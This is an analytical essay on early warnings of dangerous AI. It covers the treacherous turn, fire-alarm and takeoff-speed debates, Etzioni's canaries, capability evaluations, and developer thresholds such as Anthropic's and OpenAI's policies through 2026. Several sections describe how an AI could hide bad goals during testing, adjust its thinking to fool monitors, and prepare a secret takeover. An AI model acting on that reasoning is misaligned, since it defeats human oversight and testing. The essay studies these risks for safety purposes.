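The division probably shifts as systems improve. A very simple program can't tell that it is being tested, so if its goals are bad it will tend to show them. A more intelligent one may be able to tell. The same passing score is then weaker evidence of safety, and developers who compare this year's results with last year's could easily miss the difference.

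### What has to be true for a turn to happen

A system would hide its goals in this way only if they extended beyond the test and stayed the same through further training. A system that cared only about finishing its present task would have no reason to give up anything now for power later. Patience also matters. Suppose an attempt to escape control would succeed 2% of the time today and 50% of the time in five years. A patient system would wait, since its chances would be 25 times better. But if a system valued success half as much for every year of delay, waiting would be equivalent to only a 50% ÷ 32, or about 1.6%, chance of success today. It would do better to try at once, and it would almost certainly fail where everybody could see.

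Bostrom discusses ways of exploiting this. One, listed in Grace's notes on chapter 9, *Superintelligence 13*, is a reward that loses value so steeply over time that no long plan is worth the immediate risk of getting caught. But a developer would have to make the system care only about that reward, which is much of the alignment problem.

The system must also know that it is an AI under test, that people can shut it down, and that its circumstances may later change. Researchers have since begun to measure one part of this knowledge, evaluation awareness, in language models. Developers could try to keep a system ignorant by limiting the information it receives, but according to the notes, a strong AI might infer a lot from very little.

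The system also has to become good at concealment before somebody catches it. Tripwires, which are meant to catch it first, are automatic tests that can run without the system's knowledge and halt a project if the system's abilities or behaviour cross some boundary. Bostrom considers such limits useful only as a supplement to giving a system acceptable goals. Grace objects that confining or halting a dangerous system seems only to stall it, and that a less careful developer may soon build another. But she thinks this may be too pessimistic, because a restrained system could still be useful, perhaps even in reaching a more stable situation.

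A stall might be very useful to anyone who needs lead time. If a tripwire halts a project a year before the danger point, researchers gain a year, provided that competitors also stop or are far behind.

Finally, the system has to become strong enough for the turn to succeed, or at least strong enough to expect that it will. In the takeover scenario that Grace summarises in *Superintelligence 8*, an AI first becomes the main contributor to its own improvement. It then prepares in secret while pretending to be nice, and acts openly only at the end. It might hack, manipulate people or invent new weapons. It needn't start with all of these skills, since an AI that was good at AI research could build the ones it lacked.

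In his review, the computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that much more intelligence must bring much more power. Bostrom compares the gap between people and a superintelligence to the gap between a mouse and a person, but Davis asks whether it might be more like the gap between a mouse and an elephant. Brian Clegg, another reviewer, thinks Bostrom hasn't given enough thought to pulling the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. If they are right, a system with bad goals might wait indefinitely for its chance while doing useful work.

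These conditions are demanding, and a given system may well fail to meet one of them, which makes a treacherous turn less likely. It is still too likely for testers to ignore, because developers are trying to build systems that plan over long periods and understand the world they work in.

### Danaher's objection

Danaher, then a law lecturer at Galway, thinks the idea proves too much. The obvious way to deal with a possibly dangerous AI is to test it repeatedly in a realistic simulation and release it only after it has behaved well for long enough. Bostrom answers that an unfriendly AI would behave well too. Danaher asks what evidence could ever satisfy someone who reasons like this, and says the book contains no obvious answer.

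Danaher compares Bostrom to sceptical theists, a group of philosophers of religion. Their opponents point to suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as a deer burning to death unseen in a forest fire. They infer that some suffering really has no purpose, and that a perfectly good and all-powerful God therefore probably doesn't exist. Sceptical theists reply that people know too little about God's possible reasons to conclude that the suffering has no purpose. Danaher argues that Bostrom and the sceptical theists both reject an inference from how things seem to how they are by appealing to a mind far beyond human understanding.

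This reasoning causes a practical problem in religion. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. For all he knows, the suffering is necessary for some greater good, so it is hard to see how he can be confident that he ought to help. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn could have similar effects on how people deal with AI. If a machine can hide its intelligence until it is ready to act, Google's self-driving car or IBM's Watson, the program that won a television quiz, may already be doing so.

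Danaher sees two possible responses to this conclusion. One is to treat it as absurd and abandon or revise the idea that led to it. David Hume pointed out that no number of past sunrises proves that the sun will rise tomorrow, and people rightly ignore this when they make plans. The other is to accept the conclusion, in which case people should be far more worried than Bostrom seems to be and should shut down AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between them. He complains that people who argue about superintelligence have never settled how likely a scenario must be before it should be taken seriously.

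The comparison with Hume seems to me the weakest part of an otherwise good paper.

Hume's doubt applies to everything equally, so it gives no particular reason to expect that the sun won't rise tomorrow. The treacherous turn gives a specific reason to distrust a system's good behaviour under test, which is that the system may gain by passing. People routinely handle such cases by looking for other evidence. An employer who suspects that a clerk behaves well only on audit days can send an auditor on a different day or ask the bank for its own records.

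People who test AI can use the same remedy. In the illustration above, further passes on the same kind of test left the probability of safety at 87.5%. Suppose researchers find a way to examine the system's internal workings that exposes half of the concealed unsafe systems and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. If the system passes, the probability that it is safe rises to about 93%. Passing a second, equally accurate examination raises the figure to about 96% if its errors are unrelated to those of the first, but adds nothing if it misses exactly the same unsafe systems.

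In the passage about deliberately failed tests that Danaher quotes, Bostrom adds that programmers might secretly monitor the AI's source code and internal workings, but that a sufficiently intelligent AI would realise they might be watching and adjust its thinking. Researchers could measure how well their methods for inspecting an AI work by planting hidden goals in weaker systems and trying to find them, but they would have to hope that the methods worked as well on stronger ones.

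Imperfect evidence can still be useful. With it, we can fairly easily dismiss the suspicion that Watson, the quiz program, was forming secret plans, because engineers knew how they had built it and what it was for, and nothing in its design would account for that ability. The case for shutting down all research depends on the size of the remaining risk. Danaher suggests that a 5% or 10% risk of existential catastrophe may be enough to take seriously, but that an infinitesimal one is not. By that standard, a developer who believed the invented numbers should not release a system that had passed only behavioural tests.

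### Would clumsy attempts show first?

A more hopeful objection is that machines will be bad at deceit before they are good at it. According to *Treacherous Turn*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel argued in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies quickly becomes complicated. In this scenario, sometimes called the "sordid stumble", a system with bad goals would give itself away while it was still weak, and its makers could correct it.

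Whether he is right depends partly on what training rewards. Many tasks reward being generally more capable, but relatively few reward having exactly the goals people have. A system could therefore become clever enough to deceive before anyone had given it acceptable goals. Goertzel's point about the difficulty of lying also weakens if the system has little to lie about. A system that does honest work for years and conceals a single intention has much less to keep consistent than a spy does.

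Bostrom does allow for a brief moment of weakness, which he calls the "conception of deception", when a system has first realised that it should hide its goals but hasn't yet hidden them. He thinks it might then quickly conceal that it had ever had the thought. But learning to deceive well can take much longer than thinking of it, and children take years to get from their first lie to a convincing one. In a slow takeoff, the gap could last long enough for people to notice many failed attempts, though in a fast one it might last only an afternoon.

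The number of systems also matters. If 50 systems each had an independent 10% chance of giving themselves away, the chance of at least one doing so would be over 99%. Systems built in similar ways might not be independent, but it still seems likely that someone would notice a sign.

People could mistake an AI's early attempt at deceit for one more malfunction in a long series, particularly if they have heard many false alarms and have a product to finish. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who considers this an engineering problem and expects people to change an AI's algorithms if they regret its decisions. Bostrom's story suggests how such fixes could go wrong. After each accident, people look for errors of judgement, find them, and build a more intelligent machine. In the sandbox, too, the researchers make "some further adjustments", which Bostrom doesn't specify,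 before the results become as good as they could be.

Adjusting systems that fail a test can make passing it less informative. Take the 100 systems from before, and suppose that developers repair the 20 that failed instead of discarding them. Ten of the repairs work, and the other ten only teach the system to pass. All 100 now pass, but 20 of them are unsafe, so the probability that a passing system is safe is 80%, compared with 87.5% if the developers had discarded the failures. Repairing them would raise the probability above 87.5% only if more than seven in eight repairs worked, and the developers can't learn from the test how many did.

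## 2017 to 2021: is there a sign that people would act on?

An accurate, early warning achieves nothing unless people act on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that they wouldn't. He predicted that nothing short of the dangerous system itself would make it socially acceptable for everyone to treat the danger as near. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has no settled definition, but the term usually means a machine that can do about as wide a range of intellectual work as a person can. Such a machine would therefore arrive at roughly the start of Bostrom's takeoff.

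### The room full of smoke

Yudkowsky begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke came into the room. Students alone in the room reacted 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

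If three students together behaved as they did alone, at least one would report the smoke in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). In fact, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is large, and Yudkowsky writes that he has read a number of replications and variations with the same blatant effect.

Yudkowsky explains this inaction by embarrassment. Nobody wants to look frightened of something harmless, so each person tries to seem calm while watching the others, and mistakes their pretended calm for real calm. A fire alarm creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the alarm, knows that everyone else knows, and so on, so people can leave without losing face. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, and Yudkowsky can't recall one that signaled a real fire. If doubt about the fire kept people in their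 seats, they should ignore alarms even more readily than smoke, but they leave when an alarm sounds. He concludes that they are afraid of looking foolish, although they may sincerely believe they are just uncertain.

He suggests a test for the same confusion. Readers who feel that a 50% chance of AGI within a given number of years is too uncertain to act on should imagine that everyone else also believed the 50% and agreed on what to do about it. If they would then feel comfortable acting, uncertainty about the date wasn't what had been stopping them.

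The experiment is good evidence about the effect of company, but it included no alarm, so it can't show that an alarm would have helped. In *Beyond Fire Alarms*, Grace (2021) doubts that alarms work as Yudkowsky thinks. She describes a filmed rerun with a fire alarm added, in which the person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while the people surrounded by actors stayed where they were. In another film, people heard an alarm and waited until somebody in a vest told them to go. Grace also mentions a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, where some customers had apparently wanted to finish their meals. Films and anecdotes don't show how often this happens, but they show that an alarm can fail to get a group to act.

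Grace thinks alarms mostly help in more ordinary ways, by waking people who are asleep and giving cautious people a reason to cite besides their own fear. In a school or a student dormitory, people leave mainly because an authority requires them to.

If alarms work because somebody made a rule in advance, people could make one for AI too instead of waiting for an unmistakable event. Grace points out that a person who writes a cautious rule long before an emergency doesn't look frightened, so embarrassment is less likely to stop them. But whoever writes the rule has to decide what should set off the alarm, and most of Yudkowsky's essay is about how hard that is.

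### Experts who misjudged the distance

In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. People further from the work knew even less. Most of the world learned that atomic weapons existed from the headlines about Hiroshima.

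Yudkowsky picked these cases because the experts were wrong, so they don't show how often experts are wrong. He grants that people also said "fifty years" when it was true. He claims that a technology feels about equally distant at fifty years and at two, because in both cases the expert doesn't see how to build it. This is too strong for nuclear fission, because Leó Szilárd, who prompted Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, took the bomb seriously in the same year that Fermi doubted the chain reaction. Yudkowsky allows that some people may predict the timing correctly, but he thinks nobody else can identify them at the time.

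Even a good forecaster could give no warning at all. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every year there is a 5% chance that somebody finds the last missing idea, and that there is no sign of the discovery beforehand. The average wait is 20 years, so a well-informed forecaster would correctly say "about twenty years" every year, including the last. The estimate would not fall as the discovery approached. But the chance of a discovery within five years would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, from the outset, which could be reason enough to prepare. A forecaster can do better than this only if progress produces some sign that gets stronger as the goal comes closer.

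Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers misjudge how far away AGI is for two reasons. They rely on their own knowledge, but its arrival date depends on what researchers on the best-informed project know. Three months before the first reactor ran, Fermi had no doubts because he had seen all the results, but a physicist elsewhere might still have said it was fifty years away. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools. Yudkowsky asked people on Twitter how old an achievement in neural networks had to be before one graduate student could reproduce it in a week. The most common answer was five years.

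The first reason implies that the length of a warning depends on who gets it. The leading project might have a few months' or a few years' notice, and everyone else might have none unless the project told them. The reports to governments that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2026 would narrow that gap.

He also describes a conference panel on which famous AI researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could *not* do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. One said that a robot would not put away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking them. The other chose Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit into the case because it is too large", for example, "it" refers to the trophy. Machines were then getting 50 or 60% of the puzzles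 right, and the panellist was confident that they would not reach 80 or 90% within two years.

Yudkowsky infers that the panel's confidence about the distant future didn't come from a model of progress, since with such a model they should also have been able to say what was impossible in the next two years. One silence is weak evidence for that, and people are often surer of a broad trend than of any single event within it. A climate scientist can be confident that the 2080s will be warmer than today without knowing whether next summer will be. But Yudkowsky's question was good because it got two experts to make claims that could be proved wrong.

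### Why every sign stays arguable

Before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, some people thought such a win would require progress towards general intelligence. But Deep Blue won with methods that were good for little else. Yudkowsky expects this to keep happening, because nobody knows beforehand how much intelligence a task takes. The first impressive tasks that machines manage will therefore tend to be those whose difficulty people overestimated, so part of what people learn from each success is that the task was easier than they thought.

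He was more impressed by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, because its methods were more general. But anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easy too. Settling the argument would require watching a thousand Earths develop AI and counting how often AGI followed within ten years of a machine winning at Go. In the earlier illustration, evidence that was three times as likely if the danger was near raised the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. With only one Earth to observe, reasonable people can disagree about whether a machine winning at Go is three times as likely if the danger is near or equally likely either way.

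Yudkowsky concludes that there may be many signs that AGI is near, but that people will always be able to dispute them. When AGI is only a year or two away, the signs might be so blatant that some respected researchers say it is fifteen years away. He predicts that others will still object that no AI can write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems can now do both, at least to some standard, and people still disagree about how near AGI is.

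He doesn't expect a clearer sign to help either. He argues that a country that protects its bank accounts with nine-digit passwords probably won't fix its security after the first disaster, because a country able to learn from the disaster would have seen it coming. Likewise, institutions that ignore a danger thirty years off will probably mishandle it when it is five years off. He therefore wants people to start work at once, and he borrows a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If astronomers saw an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years, nobody sensible would wait until it was closer to think about it.

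The essay predicts that people won't *agree* on a sign, and that without agreement they won't do much. The first prediction has held up well, but the second is less clear. According to *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, a short explainer, some people saw the release of ChatGPT as a partial alarm, because it made the public more aware of AI and was followed by a significant increase in attention to AI safety. This didn't require agreement that AGI was imminent. Governments and companies also took some action after the AI incidents of 2026, while still disagreeing about how serious the danger was.

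### Would the economy give the warning?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects the signs to be much larger than Yudkowsky does. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, he predicts a slow takeoff, by which he means that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Christiano reasons that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so people will usually build it sooner. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful, and its owners would use it. Weaker systems will therefore have transformed the world before the incredibly powerful one arrives. He thinks most technologies have followed this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

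If he is right, anyone who reads the newspapers will get a warning. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. If growth were even over the four years, people could see it running at about six times the normal rate after the first year, with three years left before the one-year doubling could begin. If statisticians then took three months to publish the figures and governments took a year to decide that the boom was real, about 21 months would remain.

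Yudkowsky attacked the argument in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He expects economic growth to stay near its usual rate until everybody suddenly dies. He grants that every breakthrough has forerunners, but says they may achieve almost nothing. The first nuclear reactor was close to sustaining a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers built earlier machines, but not ones that flew 80% slower. Chimpanzees have most of the biological equipment behind human intelligence, but nowhere near a tenth of human influence on the world.

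Christiano had already addressed the comparison with chimpanzees. He wrote that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers will try to make every generation of AI useful, so usefulness should rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that a small evolutionary change to an ape's brain had still opened up many skills at once, and that AI researchers might stumble on something similar before weaker systems had changed the economy much.

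He makes two other objections that matter more for early warning. One is that the economy can be slow to absorb what a technology makes possible. By 2021 researchers could design a vaccine in a day, but trials and approvals took up most of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would barely have sped up vaccination. A system could become very capable while regulations and habits kept its effect on output small. The other is that AI systems may hide what they are doing. An AI that could conceal only 95% of its actions would have good reason to do nothing suspicious, while one that could conceal everything might act. AI's abilities would have grown gradually, but observers would see nothing suspicious until the catastrophe.

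The historical record doesn't settle the disagreement. Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, looked for times when world output had doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. He found a likely case around the beginning of agriculture, though the records are sparse. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. Even by his estimate, anyone who relied on the economy for a warning would run a serious risk of never getting one.

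By 2026 world output was still growing by only a few per cent a year, so Christiano's sign had not appeared. Its absence is weak evidence either way, because he and Yudkowsky both expect ordinary growth while AGI is still far off, and Yudkowsky expects it to continue until AGI arrives.

Even a clear economic sign might not alarm people. Output growing at 19% a year would bring higher profits and tax revenues, and perhaps cures for diseases. Many people would lose their jobs and protest, but governments might see the boom mainly as a reason to build more AI. Yudkowsky compares this to Covid. Everyone could see the pandemic, and governments reacted, but he thinks they didn't take many of the steps that would have helped, such as building more vaccine factories.

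### People often act without an alarm

Grace agrees that fear of embarrassment makes people less cautious than they should be, but not that it paralyses them. When a room smells faintly of smoke, somebody usually asks whether anyone else can smell it, somebody else gets up to look, and concern builds or fades as they find out more.

She thinks societies deal with larger dangers in much the same way. A few people began to worry that certain industrial gases were damaging the ozone layer. In 1976 the United States National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for this, and several countries then banned the gases. When biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, a few of them worried about some of the experiments. Their concern spread despite opposition from colleagues and led to a conference at Asilomar in California on how to do the work safely. Neither case had a moment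 when everyone suddenly agreed. Hiroshima may be the closest example of one, but Grace notes that Japan had still not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

These examples show that people can act without an alarm, but they leave open whether people act fast enough without one. The main international treaty on the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol, came in 1987, eleven years after the academy's report. It was still possible to act then, because the damage built up slowly and the atmosphere could recover. The biologists moved faster, but they were a small profession deciding about its own experiments, and a delay did them little harm. A delay would harm AI companies in a race much more. Grace's gradual process might work well in a takeoff lasting decades, but in one lasting a year or two, most of the process would have to happen beforehand. She herself admits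 that it doesn't look obviously up to the challenge.

Grace's advice therefore differs from Yudkowsky's. He wants people to act now because he thinks no better sign is coming. Grace wants them to keep reading the evidence while correcting for their own reluctance to look afraid, and to make it easier for others to speak up. She thinks it helps to have evidence that doesn't depend on one person's judgement. Someone who says that AI seems frightening invites more ridicule than someone who can say that the median machine-learning researcher gives a 5% chance that AI destroys the world or does something equally bad.

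Public figures can also help. Grace suggests that Stephen Hawking's warning about AI was more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because he took responsibility for the judgement and others could then repeat it.

### Etzioni's canaries

Yudkowsky had complained that nobody described an alarm for AGI and also said how much time it would leave and which work could wait until it sounded. In early 2020 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, a well-known sceptic about the danger, tried something close to this. His article in MIT Technology Review, *How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization*, proposed several "canaries", named after the birds that miners took underground because bad air would kill the birds first.

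Etzioni rejected two popular candidates. Success at games wouldn't do, because human engineers had done most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. Nor would the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, because he thought a machine that passed it would already have human-level intelligence. He wanted signs that would come sooner, and he named four:

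- **AI that formulates its own learning problems.** A teenager who wants to drive decides to take lessons, notices that her parking is poor and practises it. In 2020, engineers did all of this for a machine.
- **Cars that drive themselves as well as people do**, including in unusual situations such as a wheelchair user crossing the road.
- **AI doctors** that interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues, as well as reading scans.
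- **Limited versions of the Turing test**, such as a substantive conversation with a voice assistant. Etzioni had told Amazon's Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his bag because it was too large, and Alexa had no idea what to suggest.

Developers have clearly met the last of these. Language models discuss rich topics at length and handle the trophy example easily. Developers have partly met the second, since driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several cities, though mostly in places their makers have prepared for. No system does all of a doctor's job, but language models can question a patient and suggest a diagnosis. AI agents can set up and run machine-learning experiments, including collecting the data and detecting what went wrong, but people still choose most of the goals.

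Of Etzioni's four canaries, one milestone has been reached and the other three seem close, though even this is debatable. Somebody could say that human-level driving means driving anywhere, in any weather, and that AI is therefore not close to it. Etzioni set no score or test for any of the four, so people who would rather not act can keep raising the standard, much as Yudkowsky predicted.

Etzioni also claimed that once a canary collapsed there would be "ample time" to design reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do. He gave no figure and no argument for one. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"*, a point-by-point reply, rejects this claim and calls his view of the preparation naive. It agrees that the canaries are good signs, and for that reason expects human-level AI to be close when they collapse. If safety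 work takes many years, it has to begin before then. The reply compares Etzioni's position to cutting the budget for pandemic control because a local outbreak would always come before a pandemic.

Some of the safety work may get done on the way to AGI. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on that article, suggests that nobody could put driverless cars and AI doctors into general use without first solving limited versions of the safety problem. Those solutions might not carry over to AGI, which could have goals to conceal, as a driverless car does not.

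### Drawing a map of the milestones

Etzioni chose his signs by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic way to find them.

They start by asking experts for milestones on the way to some event. They advise against asking machine-learning researchers directly what AGI requires, because nobody is an expert on that. But researchers know the limitations of the methods they use every day, and psychologists know which human abilities machines seem to lack. Reversing a limitation gives a milestone, so "machines forget old tasks when they learn new ones" becomes "machines learn new tasks without forgetting old ones".

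The experts then draw a causal graph of the milestones, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes further progress on B possible. The group debates the arrows and votes if it can't agree. Finally, it looks for milestones with many outgoing arrows and for bottlenecks on the only route to something important. These are the canaries, because reaching one makes several other advances more likely.

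Cremer and Whittlestone tried this on high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that performs like an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. They took the milestones from Cremer's interviews with 25 experts in computer science, neuroscience and other fields, but drew the arrows themselves.

One of their three canaries is a kind of internal representation that allows "variable binding", roughly, keeping track of which thing fills which role. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and a system needs something like variable binding to tell who bit whom. On their map, arrows lead from this ability to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

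The route through concepts goes further, because a system that can handle abstract concepts can go on to posit things it can't see, such as another person's intentions. That ability is also a canary, and it leads to reasoning about causes. A machine that sees somebody pick up an umbrella could then infer that they expect rain. Flexible memory, the remaining canary, makes it possible to learn from changing data, learn continually and revise old interpretations when new information arrives. Variable binding therefore comes before at least nine other milestones. If the map is right, somebody who could monitor only one research area would do well to choose variable binding.

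Later progress has made this harder to believe. Developers trained large networks on enormous amounts of text, and within a few years the same systems improved at grammar, mathematics and reasoning about other people's intentions. There was no clear point at which variable binding was solved, and researchers still dispute how far language models have it. Continual learning remains a weakness. A canary is of little use if people can't tell whether the capability has been achieved, so each one would need its own test as well as a place on the map.

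Cremer and Whittlestone acknowledge other weaknesses. Their map is "far from definitive" because only two people drew it. New research may split a milestone into several or reveal arrows that nobody had thought of, and a point that looked minor may become a canary. The map is also less reliable for more abstract events. Errors in it could draw attention to the wrong research, and even an accurate map could speed up AI by showing developers what to work on next.

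They also note that the arrows in their graph have no dates. People need some time between the canary and whatever follows it, and in some cases there may be hardly any. Without an estimate of that delay, a canary indicates what may come next but not how soon. They suggest that later studies add timescales.

They favour a low threshold for calling something a canary, because missing a real sign would be worse than watching a false one. That makes sense for monitoring, which takes little effort, but not for halting development. In the earlier illustration of what a warning is worth, people did better to ignore an alarm that sounded in more than 37.5% of the harmless cases. A long list of canaries could easily give false alarms more often than that.

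### Can expert forecasts do the job?

Instead of agreeing on milestones, governments could ask experts when they expect AGI and act once the date came close enough. But experts' answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. A survey that Grace and colleagues published in 2017 collected forecasts from 352 researchers who had presented at two leading machine-learning conferences. Those asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years. For those asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, the figure was 121 years.

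An occupation is made up of tasks, so the answers should have been close. Yudkowsky thinks the respondents had no real estimate and said whatever sounded respectable. A more innocent possibility is that the researchers who were asked about occupations pushed their final date back to stay consistent with their earlier answers. They had first given dates for four particular jobs and then for one that they expected to take especially long to automate. Either way, a government that had promised to act when experts put AGI within fifty years would have acted or waited depending on how the question was worded.

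Cremer and Whittlestone add that surveys don't show why experts disagree or what would change their minds. Respondents also rarely have training in forecasting.

A forecast date can also depend on an unstated condition, such as AGI arriving at all. Suppose experts in an invented survey give an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century, and think that if it does, it is as likely to come before 2050 as after. Their answers imply only a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, half of the 80%. A headline might well give 2050 as the date they expect, but a rule to act when experts think AGI is more likely than not by 2050 would not be triggered.

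Experts may also be consistently wrong, and anybody who needs lead time should worry most about forecasts that put AGI too late. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts always think the remaining time is twice as long as it is. A government that waits until they say "ten years" will start preparing with five years left. If the preparations take seven years, it will finish two years late. It could correct for the error by acting when they say "fourteen years", but only if it knew how large the error was.

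Even a correct forecast can mislead people about how much time they have. The panellist correctly told Yudkowsky that machines wouldn't reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas within two years. According to a commenter on *Response to Oren Etzioni*, GPT-2 raised the best score for a language model from 63% to 71%, while people scored about 92%. GPT-2 appeared in February 2019, after the two years were up. By the end of 2019, other models were scoring around 90%. Someone reassured by the forecast would have had less than a year between seeing it come true and seeing machines nearly match people.

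Etzioni's conversation with Alexa appeared in print a few months later. He was testing a consumer product, while the best research models could already solve most puzzles of the same kind. Forecasters who judge progress by the systems they can use themselves are likely to underestimate it too, and the error will grow if companies keep their strongest systems private for longer.

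## 2023 to 2026: capability tests and task length as warnings

A company that tests a system during development may find a dangerous ability long before anyone outside uses the system. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) proposed that developers run such tests routinely and use the results to decide what to train and release. The risks it considered were harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Its 21 authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Christiano.

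They want developers to find out whether a model could cause such harm and whether it would. Tests of dangerous capabilities address the first question. A tester might ask a model to find a software flaw and write a program that exploits it. Tests of alignment address the second question. A tester might leave a password within reach and see whether the model uses it without permission.

As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming somebody misused it or its goals were bad. A developer can apply this rule without knowing the model's goals, which avoids part of the problem that the treacherous turn creates. The problem returns at release, when the developer needs strong assurance that the model will behave as intended. Shevlane and colleagues expect tests for this to be the hardest to build.

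Most of the early warning would come from weaker models. Before a large training run, developers can study their previous models and small experimental ones to try to forecast what the new model will be able to do. They can then test that model at regular intervals during the run. If the results are worrying, they can delay or pause the run, look for the cause, change the training method, or settle for a smaller model.

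A footnote in the paper advises developers to have other useful projects ready for computers that a pause leaves idle, and to avoid promising customers or investors a release date. Such steps lower the cost of responding to a warning, so a weaker warning can justify a response. In the earlier illustration of what a warning is worth, halving the cost of preparing would lower the probability at which preparing made sense from 40% to 20%.

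The forecasts can fail because some abilities appear only in larger models. If a small model can't write a working attack at all, testing it may not show that a model ten times its size will do so easily.

### Thresholds and buffers

A test result works as a warning only if someone has decided which result should prompt action. Many developers have therefore adopted capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said in advance that they will add safeguards or stop.

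Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. It described levels of capability, listed the safeguards for each, and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

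In the 2023 policy, Anthropic also committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute counts improvements in training methods as extra computing power. Anthropic aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that its tests would give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the danger would begin.

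In a made-up example, a training run uses computing power at a steady rate and would reach the warning level on day 10 and the danger level on day 60. If Anthropic tests on day 9 and finds nothing, the next test comes on day 36, when effective compute has quadrupled. That test begins 24 days before the danger level, although the two levels are 50 days apart. If testing takes two weeks, ten days are left to decide and act.

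The buffer was still a good idea, since without one the alarm could easily have come after the danger. Its weakness is that it measures effective compute, which goes into a model, and nobody knows whether a sixfold increase always produces the same gain in ability. If a skill appears suddenly, a small increase in compute might be enough to produce it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's original pledge to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Firstpost reported that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted* (2026) quotes the new policy's argument that if one developer paused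 while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the world could end up less safe. Anthropic would now hold back only in narrower circumstances, which include having a significant lead over its competitors.

The new version relies more on disclosure. It has Anthropic publish a roadmap of planned safety work and regular risk reports, some of which outside reviewers examine. In April, Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, the power to request such reviews.

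Anthropic has a point about pausing alone, because, as with Bostrom's tripwires, a halt at one company gives the world little extra time if rivals are close behind. But the pledge was valuable because the company made it in 2023, when stopping was still hypothetical. Under the new policy, Anthropic would decide whether to stop when it has a powerful model nearly ready and competitors are about to release theirs, which is when it would lose the most by stopping. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

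### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI's thresholds were tested most seriously in 2026, over hacking. Its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023, has a High and a Critical level. OpenAI says it will not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A Critical model must also have safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

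OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and exploit them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only the goal. These definitions leave room for judgement, since OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many".

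On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated, as a precaution, as High in cybersecurity. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, was Critical. The announcement was based on tests that were a few days old, and OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached its conclusion the night before. OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later.

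The first Critical model came 208 days, or just under seven months, after the first High one. Anyone who took the February announcement as a sign that Critical was coming had that long to prepare, but OpenAI hadn't said how long the next step would take. The August announcement came 25 days before the designation and 27 days before the release. The government in the earlier example, which needed four months to decide what to do, would have had enough time after the February announcement but not after the August one.

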